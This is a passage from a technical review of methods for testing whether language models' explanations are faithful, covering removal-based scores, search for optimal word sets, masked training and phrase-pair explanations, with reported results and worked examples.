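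The correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answer and how often the explanations credited it rose from .274 to .873 for Qwen and from .335 to .924 for Gemma. Much of this gain follows from the design, since a remark that has been removed from the question can't influence the answer. Luo and colleagues also measured how much the explanations helped another model predict answers to related questions, on a scale where 0 means no help and 1 is perfect. These scores rose from −.083 to .211 for Qwen and from −.190 to .125 for Gemma. They are better evidence than the correlations, but the confidence intervals for both new scores include 0.

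### Training models to name their most influential word

Doi and colleagues asked whether training could improve a model's choice of words. Nobody can write correct explanations to train on, because the right words depend on the model. They therefore constructed explanations from the model's own behaviour. For each word w in a text, they calculated:

influence of w = f(x) − f(x with w redacted)

A word's influence is the comprehensiveness of the set containing only that word, so the most influential word is the best one-word explanation by that measure. The training example for the attribution style was this word itself. For the redaction style, it was the text with the word redacted. For the counterfactual style, in which the model edits the text to change its own answer, it was the text with the word replaced by one that favoured the next most likely answer.

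They trained two Llama 2 derivatives, Tulu 2 7B and 13B, separately for each style and task. Each training set mixed 50,000 such examples with 10,000 of the models' original training examples. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) and the topic of news headlines (AGNews). The table shows the share of one-word explanations that passed before and after training, on about 5,000 other texts per task.

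| Model and task | Listed word, before | Listed word, after | Redaction, before | Redaction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Sentiment140 | .120 | .300 | .102 | .271 |
| 7B, SNLI | .199 | .457 | .244 | .355 |
| 7B, AGNews | .248 | .199 | .237 | .323 |
| 13B, Sentiment140 | .140 | .255 | .110 | .204 |
| 13B, SNLI | .177 | .299 | .317 | .306 |
| 13B, AGNews | .185 | .281 | .149 | .265 |

Training on the explanations helped in five of the six cases for each style. Training on the correct classifications instead brought little or no improvement for listed words, so the gains came from the explanations. On Sentiment140, even the best single word passes in about a third of texts. The trained models reached about 88% and 84% of that maximum, assuming the training and test texts are equally hard.

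These rates aren't comparable with Madsen and colleagues', because Doi and colleagues didn't offer "unknown" as an answer. An explanation passed only if the model switched to another class. Without "hate" in "I hate waking up early", a model that can't determine the sentiment may well still answer "negative", and the explanation fails. This is probably one reason why even the best word passes so rarely.

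The redaction scores also need care, because Doi and colleagues excluded every reply that redacted more than one word or changed the rest of the text. On Sentiment140, 886 of the smaller model's 5,000 redactions were usable before training and 4,706 were usable afterwards, so much of what the model learned was to follow the instructions. If unusable replies count as failures, its pass rate rose from about 2% to 26%, a much larger gain than the table suggests.

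Doi and colleagues then let the models list as many words as they liked. Training raised the pass rate on Sentiment140 from .216 to .451 for the smaller model and from .234 to .435 for the larger one. Longer lists could have produced this gain, but the trained models also did better when compared only on lists of the same length, from one word to five. The improvement was not consistent for redactions or edits. Training the larger model to list words on Sentiment140 also raised its pass rate for lists by .072 on SNLI and .044 on AGNews, without any training on those tasks.

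The paper also reports that skill transferred between styles. A model trained to list words became better at redacting or editing them too, but the evidence is uneven. After the larger model learned to list words on Sentiment140, only 175 of its 5,000 redactions were usable, and on AGNews only one was. There is far more evidence for transfer in the other direction, since models trained to redact or edit still produced at least 3,293 usable word lists in every task.

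Because the training examples are the words that do best on the test, a model might learn to pass the test without learning anything about itself. Doi and colleagues looked at the words in the explanations that passed. A model trained on tweets named words such as "not", "hate" and "love" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines, so it hadn't memorised one fixed list. It could still have learned which words usually matter for a task. To rule this out, someone would have to check whether the words a model names suit that model better than another one.

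Training may also have changed the classifier. In Doi and colleagues' results, training on word lists lowered accuracy on AGNews from .750 to .532 for the smaller model and from .815 to .597 for the larger one, although they report no significant drop. A weaker classifier may change its answer more easily no matter which word is redacted. Redacting a random word before and after training would have shown how large this effect is.

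Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, train models to write free-text explanations rather than select words, but their reward would also work for selected words. They insert a word or phrase into the prompt, then reward the model for mentioning the insertion if it changed the answer and for leaving it out if it didn't, so the model can't maximize its reward by citing everything.

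### Whether removal tests suit self-explanations at all

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue against using redaction to test faithfulness, based on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind such tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single run proves little. Repeating the runs addresses this problem. If a model answers "negative" in 95 of 100 runs on the full review and in 20 of 100 after the redaction, chance is not a plausible explanation. Madsen and colleagues ran each prompt only once, but at a setting that allows little randomness.

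Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the removed words were important. A pass rate is therefore unreliable on its own, and the natural control is to make random redactions of the same size. If the model is just fragile, random redactions will change its answer about as often as removing the named words does. Fayyaz and colleagues found this pattern for Llama-3-8B on e-SNLI.

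The remaining assumption is that parts of the input contribute independently, with some more important than others. The main concern, as with ChatGPT's lists, is that a model may answer from its training instead of the text. Redacting everything is a useful control for this. If a model still answers "negative" when the entire review is hidden, no list of words could have passed, so the failure isn't evidence that the model chose the wrong ones. The failure still counts against the explanation because the model didn't need the words it named.

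This reply is strongest for Madsen and colleagues' prompt, which asks the model to list the words it can't answer without. If the model still answers when those words are removed, the list was wrong by the prompt's standard, whatever the reason. When a chatbot lists "the main reasons" in ordinary conversation, the list doesn't imply that the model couldn't answer without them, so a failed removal test is weaker evidence against it.

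Herrewijnen and colleagues also worry that inputs written by a model may contain hidden patterns that the model can use to pass the test. This concern applies to the redaction style, where the model writes the text it later classifies, but hardly to word lists, because a script replaces the words. Lists are therefore safer, and Doi and colleagues' results suggest that models also follow the instructions for lists more reliably.

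Herrewijnen and colleagues think a model has no access to the process behind its answers. *Mind the Gap* similarly suggests that when a model picks out words from the input, it is guessing at an explanation based on its training data. But Madsen and colleagues note that a model could give faithful explanations without any self-knowledge if it imitated people well enough in both classifying and explaining. Removal tests score the words regardless of how the model arrived at them.

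There is also evidence that a model's explanations of its own answers contain more than an outsider could guess. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test explanations without removing anything from the input. They show a second model a question, the first model's answer and sometimes its explanation, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to a similar question. The similar questions are real records from the same dataset, not artificially altered ones. For example, one might describe another patient who differs in at most two respects. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by 11% to 37%. The model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

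Mayne and colleagues tested free-text explanations. These can describe how a feature mattered as well as name it, so a bare list of words might help predictors less. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) scored free-text self-explanations with two metrics, one from Madsen and colleagues, and found that the two could differ substantially on which explanations were the most faithful.

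Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions. But they add that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so their proposal still needs a test of faithfulness. Their objections are best read as a list of controls: repeated runs, random redactions of the same size and a fully redacted text. None of these controls requires access to the model's probabilities.

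## Sets found by searching for the best score

Doi and colleagues could find a model's most influential word by redacting each word in turn. Finding the best set of several words is much harder, because a 120-word passage has about 3.65 billion sets of six. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) used the removal scores themselves to search for such sets.

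They treat an explanation as a mask, e, which has a 1 for each token to keep and a 0 for each token to hide. For a text of d tokens and a permitted share s, the search for sufficiency looks for the mask that minimises

f(x) − f(x with only the tokens marked 1)

subject to: number of 1s ≤ s × d, rounded up

Hase and colleagues solve this separately for s = 5, 10, 20 and 50%, then average the four scores. For comprehensiveness, they seek the mask that maximises the fall in confidence while keeping at least 95, 90, 80 or 50% of the tokens, so it removes at most 5, 10, 20 or 50%. The paper's formulas reverse the two directions, presumably by mistake, since its text gives the usual ones.

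### The search procedure

Checking every set is possible only for short texts. For longer ones, Hase and colleagues introduce parallel local search, which works as follows for a set of k tokens:

1. Draw ten random sets of k tokens and score each one.
2. In each set, swap one selected token for one unselected token. If any of the ten searches has already scored the result, keep swapping until a new set turns up.
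3. Score the new set. Keep it if it beats the old one, and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat until each search has scored 100 sets, then take the best set that any of them found.

This takes 1,000 runs of the model for each size. In the four-word review, a search for the best pair on sufficiency might start with "drama" and "today", which score .95 − .60 = .35. Swapping "today" for "moving" improves the score to .11. Swapping "drama" for "today" would then worsen it to .15, so the search rejects that swap. Swapping "drama" for "superb" gives {"superb", "moving"} a score of .03, and no other pair scores lower.

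### Results against LIME and gradients

Hase and colleagues tested the search on 500 texts from each of several datasets, using ten separately trained copies of BERT. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. For datasets with questions or claims, they hid only tokens in the accompanying text. Each table cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random search | Local search |
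|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | .340 / .438 | .822 / .200 | .874 / −.015 | .880 / −.017 |
| BoolQ | .168 / .208 | .520 / .022 | .558 / −.006 | .728 / −.012 |
| Evidence Inference | .265 / .012 | .476 / −.161 | .428 / −.171 | .563 / −.208 |
| FEVER | .178 / .097 | .339 / −.002 | .325 / −.015 | .377 / −.020 |
| MultiRC | .155 / .132 | .398 / −.052 | .353 / −.074 | .400 / −.102 |

Local search has the best scores throughout, although its lead over LIME on MultiRC comprehensiveness is negligible. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one, scores far worse. Simple gradients do even worse, with comprehensiveness between .015 and .071.

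Random search draws 1,000 random sets of the right size and keeps the best, whereas a random baseline averages over random sets. LIME still looks weak by comparison, because random search found sets with better sufficiency than LIME's on all five datasets.

However, the comparison isn't quite even, because LIME used about 1,000 runs to produce one ranking, which Hase and colleagues then cut at all four sizes, while the search used 1,000 runs for each size. When they gave the search only 250 runs per size, search methods were significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME was better in 8. Most of LIME's wins were on comprehensiveness. On MultiRC, for example, LIME scored .398 and local search scored .284. Hase and colleagues therefore suggest LIME for someone who wants high comprehensiveness at many sizes with limited compute.

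For short texts, checking every possible set shows how close a search comes to the best attainable score. On the 500 shortest sentences from SST-2, the best sets had an average comprehensiveness of .5629. Local search reached .5628 and random search .5611, so random search is nearly sufficient for these sentences. On the much longer FEVER texts, local search was still improving after 1,000 runs, so better sets probably exist.

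### A curve without a ranking

A ranking produces nested sets, because its top two words always include its top word. Separate searches have no such restriction. Suppose a review consists of the words "decent", "not" and "bad", and a model gives these probabilities of "positive":

| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | .50 |
| decent | .75 |
| not | .45 |
| bad | .15 |
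| decent, not | .60 |
| decent, bad | .40 |
| not, bad | .85 |
| decent, not, bad | .90 |

The best single word for sufficiency, where lower is better, is "decent", which scores .90 − .75 = .15. The best pair is "not" and "bad", which scores .05. No ranking can produce both sets, because the pair doesn't include "decent". The two sets average .10, while the best ranking starts with "decent" and then "not", which gives scores of .15 and .30 and an average of .225.

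Plotting the best score at each size gives a curve much like the one used for ERASER's AOPC, but it doesn't require ranking the words. A method that selects unranked sets can therefore have a curve too, as long as it can produce a set of any requested size. A person's highlight or a chatbot's list still gives only one point, but an evaluator can compare that point with the best set of the same size. This best score is also the upper limit that would be needed to rescale set scores between the best and worst possible.

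A drawback of the curve for readers of the explanation is that one text can have eight different best sets, because Hase and colleagues search separately for each measure and size. In the example, the best pair for comprehensiveness is "decent" and "not", because removing them leaves only "bad" and lowers the probability by .75. The best pair for sufficiency, "not" and "bad", has a comprehensiveness of .15. The results table scores each set only on the measure used to find it, so it doesn't show how well a single set would do on both.

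The .75 is also more than the .40 that the model loses when the whole review is removed. Searches for comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both get better scores by not selecting words that count against the answer. These words stay in the review when comprehensiveness is measured. They are left out when sufficiency is measured, which probably explains many of the negative scores in the results table.

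### Searching for an ordering

Zhou and Shah search for a ranking instead. They call a measure solvable if someone can search for the explanation that scores best on it. They use their result to question why researchers invent methods such as LIME and then test them. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency really define a good explanation, they argue, a search could find the best one directly.

The search maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every cut-off. A 19-word sentence, the average length in the test, has about 10¹⁷ possible orderings, so beam search keeps only the 100 most promising partial orderings at each step. This works because the score is a sum with one term per cut-off, and each term depends only on which words come before the cut.

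| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | .327 | .108 | .218 |
| Occlusion | .509 | .040 | .469 |
| Integrated gradients | .525 | .044 | .481 |
| SHAP | .612 | .034 | .578 |
| LIME | .682 | .033 | .649 |
| Beam search | .740 | .020 | .720 |

SHAP averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Beam search beat SHAP and the other methods on both measures, and it was slightly faster than LIME (4.4 seconds per sentence versus 4.8). When beam search kept only one beginning at each step, it still gave a difference of 0.697 and took 0.4 seconds.

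These scores aren't comparable with Hase and colleagues' because the cut-offs, texts and models differ. In principle, though, a separate search at each size can never do worse than an ordering, because it could return the same set the ordering gives at that size. An ordering is more convenient for lengthening an explanation gradually, because each step only adds a word. Someone who will show only a single set of five words has no reason to require nested sets.

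### Inputs unlike the training data

For each explanation, a search tries hundreds of versions of the text with words removed, which gives it many chances to find one that the model handles strangely. Hase and colleagues object to such out-of-distribution inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to unfamiliar inputs may reflect something else. They aren't convinced by the usual objection, that damage to the text may explain part of the fall in confidence, when it is applied to a single trained model, because removing the words plainly caused the fall.

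Their example is a model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Hiding the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The word's importance is the model's score for the word minus its score for the mask, and the mask's score depends largely on arbitrary things such as the random numbers that initialised the network.

Their remedy is to train the model on masked texts. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens visible. Test accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, but accuracy on texts with randomly hidden tokens rose by up to 22.9 points.

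Masked training also lowered the best comprehensiveness that local search found, from .728 to .478 on BoolQ and from .563 to .387 on Evidence Inference. On SNLI, the best sufficiency worsened from −.017 to .142. Hase and colleagues think the original scores were easier to optimise because unfamiliar inputs often push a model's confidence to an extreme. This is plausible, but the comparison involves two different models, and masked training also teaches a model to answer from whatever evidence remains, which would lower comprehensiveness even if every input had been familiar. Local search remained the best method in nearly every comparison, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on unfamiliar inputs.

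The remedy is incomplete because training uses random masks, while a search looks for unusual ones. Matching the two exactly would mean running the search during training, which Hase and colleagues estimate could take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. Brief experiments along these lines seemed to produce less robust models.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, combined masked training with Zhou and Shah's beam search. They left half of each training batch intact and masked the other half at random rates between 0 and 100%, so the model learned to cope with any number of missing tokens. On average across 16 datasets, this training didn't reduce performance on complete texts. A statistical test on the model's internal representations flagged masked texts as unfamiliar in some cases without this training, but with it only in a few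 datasets at 100% masking.

Madsen and colleagues then measured how much faster performance fell when they masked tokens in ranked order than in random order. On SST-2, the area between the two curves was .564 for beam search, .516 for occlusion and .318 for integrated gradients. On bAbI-2, a set of artificial stories with questions, the three were nearly equal, at .411, .402 and .403. They recalculated each ranking after every round of masking, which makes occlusion close to a simple search and helps explain its good results.

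Masked training isn't an option for a model that can't be retrained. Hase and colleagues found that the accuracy of such a model depends on how tokens are removed. Accuracy fell least when they blocked the model's attention to the removed tokens or replaced them with mask tokens. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more. After masked training, the choice of method hardly mattered.

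Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction for missingness bias that leaves the original model unchanged. In one example of this bias, a classifier correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out and the tumour is still visible. They fit a linear adjustment to the model's raw class scores so that its predictions on randomly masked inputs match its predictions on the complete ones. They measure the bias by how far masking shifts the overall frequencies of the predicted classes. The adjustment often reduced this shift more than retraining on masked inputs, though retraining did better on the brain scans.

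LIME and SHAP explanations of the adjusted brain-scan model also had better sufficiency. Part of this gain follows from the design of the adjustment, which is meant to restore the original answer when features are missing, and that is what sufficiency measures. A fair comparison would also check how much the adjustment improves the scores of random sets. The method needs the model's class scores, which some commercial language models don't provide.

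Another approach is to remove fewer features at a time. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model on random masks, then remove only a random part of the selected set and average over many draws. A cap keeps the number of removed features within the range seen during fine-tuning. With a cap of 10%, for example, each draw from a 100-word text removes at most 10 words, even if the selected set has 40. This works for unranked explanations because it depends only on which words are in the set. To test the method, they added increasing amounts of random error to good explanations, which gave them a known order of quality. Their scores recovered this order better than earlier measures did. Ordinary removal sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

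Removing only part of a set can understate the importance of words that duplicate each other. In the four-word review, removing one word at random from {"superb", "moving"} lowers the probability by .09 on average, compared with .35 for removing both. For {"superb", "drama"}, removing one word at random lowers it by .07 on average, so the better pair still scores higher, but by .02 instead of the .20 found when both words are removed.

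The meaning of "sufficient" also depends on what fills the gaps. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes filling them with fixed values, with values sampled from a distribution, and with values chosen by an attack on the model. A set that preserves the answer against an attack meets a much stricter standard than one that preserves it when the other words are blank.

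### Whether a searched set exploits the score

Even with familiar inputs, a search may find a set that scores well without being a good explanation. Hase and colleagues discuss a model that counts digits to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. Keeping a single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", so a search for a small sufficient set would return one digit, although the model counted all the 8s and 1s. They reply that if the best solution is unsatisfying, the objective is at fault, not the search. They are right, but this means a better search can produce a worse explanation when the objective is incomplete. Comprehensiveness would expose the problem in this example, because removing a single 8 from a sequence with three 8s and one 1 still leaves more 8s than 1s.

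Zhou and Shah tested whether their search had overfitted by exploiting peculiarities of the two measures or of the model. They first scored its rankings on measures it hadn't optimised. Changing the answer required removing 25.2% of the words, the lowest share of any method, compared with 28.1% for LIME. Removing only the top word changed the answer in 25.0% of sentences, slightly below LIME's 25.5% and occlusion's 26.4%. These tests also involve removing words, so they are fairly similar to the two measures the search optimised.

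They also shuffled the rankings slightly, because a score that depended on a few unusual combinations of words should then drop sharply. The search's comprehensiveness fell a little faster than the other methods' but stayed the highest, even after many words had changed places. In a separate comparison with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is, only LIME's rankings agreed with the ratings better than the search's did.

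The hardest test planted the answer in advance. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, inserted words or sentences that revealed those labels, and trained new models, which had to rely on the insertions. They then measured what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top:

| Planted evidence | LIME | SHAP | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both classes | 1.00 | .98 | 1.00 |
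| A sentence, both classes | .72 | .61 | .67 |
| A sentence, one class only | .84 | .75 | .92 |
| Replaced words, both classes | .63 | .65 | .60 |
| Replaced words, one class only | .54 | .62 | .54 |

Zhou and Shah conclude that the results largely dispel the worry about overfitting. The search does perform well beyond its target measures, but it loses its clear lead there. It is ahead of LIME in one row, level in two and behind in two. Its .07 advantage over LIME on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is therefore weak evidence about which method better identifies what the model uses.

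Their reassurance also applies less to sets searched one size at a time. An ordering has to do well at some 20 cut-offs on both measures, so a lucky result at one contributes little. A single set has to do well only once, on one altered text, so its good score is more likely to be luck. Scoring the chosen set again with a different method of removal would check for this with little extra computation.

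Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, build some protection into the search. Their MaRC method, which Namazov and colleagues applied to human rights cases, lets each word's mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It also links the values of neighbouring words, which favours whole phrases, and adds random noise so that the result doesn't depend on one exact input.

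Despite these precautions, MaRC's large advantage over LIME in the human rights cases appeared only on the kind of score it was built to maximise. MaRC scored far higher on normalised comprehensiveness, but when Namazov and colleagues hid the selected passages and measured how well the classifier still predicted the Court's findings, hiding LIME's selections did slightly more damage. F1 fell from .77 to .41 without LIME's passages and to .44 without MaRC's. Hiding random passages lowered it only to .54, so MaRC had still found text that mattered to the classifier.

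## Words, word pairs and phrases compared at equal length

A search can return a set with any number of words. Many other methods build explanations from larger units, like word pairs or phrases, so counting the items in an explanation does not give the number of words. Larger units matter when a model compares two texts, such as a claim and a piece of evidence, because its answer may depend on a relation between words in different texts, which a list of single words leaves out.

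In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared single words, word pairs and phrase pairs. Each pair has one member from each text. All three types of explanation are ranked. Sun's thesis, which reprints the paper, illustrates them with a claim about the Rodney King riots. The top single words might be "Rodney" and "California". The top word pairs might be "Rodney" with "Rodney" and "USA" with "California". The top phrase pairs might be "Rodney King riots" with the same phrase in the evidence, and "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

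Removing the top two items therefore removes two, four or 16 words. A fixed k was fair for ChatGPT's lists, where every item was one word, but here it would give phrase pairs a large advantage.

### The dynamic threshold

Sun and colleagues let the phrase pairs set the length. For an input x:

θ(x, k) = number of different tokens in the top k phrase pairs for x

They then take items from the top of the other two rankings until those items also cover θ tokens. A token that appears in two pairs counts once. The threshold is "dynamic" because phrases vary in length from one input to the next.

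Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, give a pair of sentences that works well as an example: "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking". A model should say that they contradict each other. Suppose it comes with these invented explanations:

| Type | Items, most important first | Items needed to cover four words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase pairs | "two women" + "two men"; "are running" + "are walking" | 1 |
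| Word pairs | "women" + "men"; "women" + "walking"; "running" + "walking" | 3 |
| Single words | "men"; "women"; "walking"; "running" | 4 |

With k = 1, the top phrase pair covers four words, so θ is 4. The first word pair covers two words, the second adds only "walking", and the third adds "running".

Removing the four single words leaves "two are" in both sentences, which removes the contradiction. Removing the phrase pair, "two women" and "two men", leaves "are running" and "are walking", which still conflict, so the model's prediction may well stay the same. Half the words in the phrase pair are "two", which lowers its comprehensiveness. It can still score well on sufficiency, because the two phrases conflict by themselves.

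Word pairs and phrases can't always add up to exactly θ words. If θ were 3 and the top word pairs were "women" + "men" and "running" + "walking", the count would jump from two to four. An evaluator could score both sizes and average the scores.

### Results in twelve cases

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and BART, two older language models, on SNLI's sentence pairs and FEVER's factual claims. They scored single words with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, and word pairs with two-word versions of the same techniques. For phrase pairs, they applied a clustering algorithm to the word-pair scores to find groups of strongly linked words, then joined neighbouring words into phrases. This gave 12 combinations of model, dataset and technique. In the removal tests, they used the top three phrase pairs and replaced removed tokens with mask tokens.

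| Type | Most comprehensive | Most sufficient | Compared with random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Better on both tests |
| Word pairs | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | Mostly less comprehensive with integrated gradients; struggled on sufficiency on FEVER |
| Phrase pairs | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 | Always more comprehensive; struggled on sufficiency on FEVER |

Seven wins out of 12 is weak evidence. If the winner of each case were chosen at random from the three types, one of them would win seven or more cases about a fifth of the time. Phrase pairs never had the best comprehensiveness, which is stronger evidence because it would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Both figures are only rough because the 12 cases share models and datasets.

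Sun and colleagues attribute the good sufficiency of phrase pairs to their coherence, which may be right. But any intact phrase may be easier for a model to use than the same number of scattered words, so good sufficiency alone doesn't show that the method chose the right phrases. The comparison with random phrase pairs tests whether it did, and on FEVER the chosen pairs did not clearly outperform the random ones.

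The random selections also match the phrase pairs only in average length. If the phrase pairs cover 4 tokens in one text and 20 in another, the random baseline selects 12 in both. Matching the length in each text would be better, since the effect may not grow linearly with the number of tokens removed.

The tests also average over different numbers of words for each type of feature. According to the paper's appendix, Sun and colleagues masked one item, then two, and so on up to the limit. If three phrase pairs have four different words each, this means masking 4, 8 and 12 words, an average of 8. Single words go from 1 to 12 in steps of one, an average of 6.5. Phrase pairs therefore keep some advantage on both tests, which makes the result for single words on comprehensiveness more convincing and the result for phrase pairs on sufficiency less so. The threshold has a value for every k, so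 scoring all three types only at 4, 8 and 12 words would fix the problem.

### Changed answers instead of lost confidence

ERASER measures how far the probability of the original answer falls, but Sun and colleagues count how often the answer changes, as Huang and colleagues' decision-flip measure does. In Sun and colleagues' paper, the formula for sufficiency gives 1 when the answer stays the same, so a higher score should be better. But the paper's charts label lower scores as better, so they presumably show the share of answers that changed.

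Like other pass-or-fail tests, this test does not measure partial losses of confidence. In the four-word review, no removal lowers the probability of "positive" below .50, so {"superb", "moving"} and {"drama", "today"} would both get a comprehensiveness of 0.

This choice probably isn't why phrase pairs score poorly on comprehensiveness. Ray Choudhury and colleagues, who introduced the clustering approach, scored their phrase pairs by the fall in probability and also found them often sufficient but not always comprehensive. In their test, random phrases were much more comprehensive than the pairs.

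### What flattening loses

A removal test masks individual tokens, so Sun and colleagues flatten the pairs into one pool of words, which they list as a limitation. Pairing "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking" explains the contradiction between the two sentences. Pairing "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men" doesn't explain it, but gets identical scores because the same four words go into the pool.

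The paper's comparison with human annotations shows how much can disappear. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with people's annotations once for whole pairs and once for the pooled words. These are the average precision scores, in percent, for phrase pairs based on attention and for random ones:

| Model and dataset | Pairs, attention | Pairs, random | Pooled words, attention | Pooled words, random |
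|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 57.4 | 33.8 | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| BERT, FEVER | 28.1 | 19.3 | 68.7 | 67.5 |
| BART, SNLI | 47.3 | 28.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| BART, FEVER | 20.7 | 16.8 | 65.3 | 69.5 |

For BERT on SNLI, the selected word pairs beat random pairs by almost 24 points when the score takes the pairing into account, but by only about one point when it doesn't. For BART on FEVER, ignoring the pairing turns a small lead into a deficit. These scores measure agreement with people, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness, but a removal test also loses the pairing information if it pools the words from all the pairs.

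Ray Choudhury and colleagues came closer to testing the pairing itself. Their annotators had marked matching phrases in the two texts, and one baseline kept one phrase of each pair but replaced its partner with a random phrase. For the shortest phrases, the intact pairs most relevant to the correct label were more comprehensive than these broken pairs in five of the six combinations of dataset and label. This is evidence that the partner matters, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the two phrases together, because two phrases that matter separately would give the same result.

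Comparing joint and separate removals would test this directly. In the four-word review, removing "superb" and "moving" together causes a drop of .35, while removing them separately causes drops of .11 and .07. The remaining .17 appears only when both words are removed. For "superb" and "drama", the joint drop is .15 and the separate drops are .11 and .03, leaving .01. An explanation that pairs "superb" with "moving" has therefore identified a real interaction, although here the interaction is that either word can substitute for the other.

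Sun and colleagues also ran one test that keeps the pairing. They trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from texts with the explanation marked, using the same number for both halves of a pair. At matched length, phrase pairs helped most in nine of the 12 cases by the paper's count. But the three types of explanation also mark different words, so showing that the pairing itself helped would require another run with the same phrases and shuffled numbers.

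### When an unranked set fixes the length

The threshold carries over easily to an unranked set of words S. Its own size becomes the budget, and each ranking supplies its top |S| words:

θ(x) = |S|

This suits a finished highlight, whose length can't change, and flattening loses nothing, since a plain set of words has no pairs.

The alternative is to tell the explainer how many words to name, but this changes the explanation, because the list is longer or shorter than the one it would have given otherwise. When Fayyaz and colleagues told Llama-3-8B how many words people had highlighted in each medical biography, its agreement with those highlights rose from 46.5% to 60.0%.

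Results are easy to read when the number of selected features is fixed in advance. In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether a shopper would buy a product again and name exactly three of 28 features of the purchase history. They then neutralised those features in a separately trained recommender by setting them to typical values. They did the same with three features from each rival method and three random ones. On Walmart's data, neutralising GPT-4o's features lowered the quality of a tree-based recommender's top five suggestions by .059, compared with .019 for random features and .126 for features from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. On a small public grocery dataset, neutralising GPT-4o's features slightly improved the suggestions, while neutralising TreeSHAP's features lowered their quality by .084.

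TreeSHAP should do better than GPT-4o because it had access to the recommender and GPT-4o didn't. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures whether the named features help predict purchases, not whether GPT-4o relied on them. They also tested only 100 customers per dataset, so small differences are unreliable.

Matching by length removes most of the benefit of padding a set with useless words. In the four-word review, {"superb", "moving"} has a comprehensiveness of .35, the same as the top two words of the ranking "superb", "moving", "drama", "today". Adding "today" to the set leaves its score at .35, but the set now loses to the ranking's top three words, which score .45. Selecting the whole review produces another tie, since the ranking then removes every word too. A very long set can therefore never lose by much, so a narrow loss near full length is weak evidence that the set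 is faithful.

Dividing scores by length is a poorer substitute. Ray Choudhury and colleagues couldn't rank their annotators' phrase pairs, so they divided the scores by the number of altered tokens and also gave the random baselines similar lengths. Division can penalise padding in comprehensiveness scores, but it doesn't work for sufficiency, where lower is better. The sufficiency of "superb" alone is .10, and adding "moving" and then "drama" lowers it to .03 and then 0. The longest set still scores best whether the divisor is the number of words kept or the number removed.

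The set and the rankings should also be drawn from the same words. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* found that attribution methods tend to emphasise structural and formatting tokens in language models' inputs. If a ranking covers the whole prompt but the model is only allowed to name words from the review, tokens that the set couldn't have included can fill the top places in the ranking.

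In an equal-length comparison, the explanation that sets the length also determines how many words the others must supply. With three phrase pairs of four words each, the single-word ranking has to supply 12 words, although a user might only see its top three. Sun and colleagues' results don't show whether three single words would explain an answer better than one phrase pair. An unranked set also sets the length for any ranking it is compared with, and a long set may force the ranking to include many features whose scores mean little.

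Scoring the ranking at neighbouring sizes shows this. In the four-word review, the ranking's comprehensiveness is .11 with one word, .35 with two and .45 with three. The padded set {"superb", "moving", "today"} scores .35, so its three words only match the ranking's top two. The same method can compare unranked sets of different lengths, by finding the number of words at which the ranking equals each set. The sets' margins over the ranking aren't directly comparable because they are measured at different sizes.

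## Sentences named as the source of generated text

When a chatbot answers a question about a long document and cites sentences 302, 303 and 306, the citation is an unranked explanation of what it wrote. If the model used those sentences, removing them should affect what it writes. The formulas so far compare the probability of a class such as "positive", but a written statement has no class. An evaluator can instead remove the cited sentences and measure how likely the model is to write the same statement again, or have it write a new text and check whether the statement is still there.

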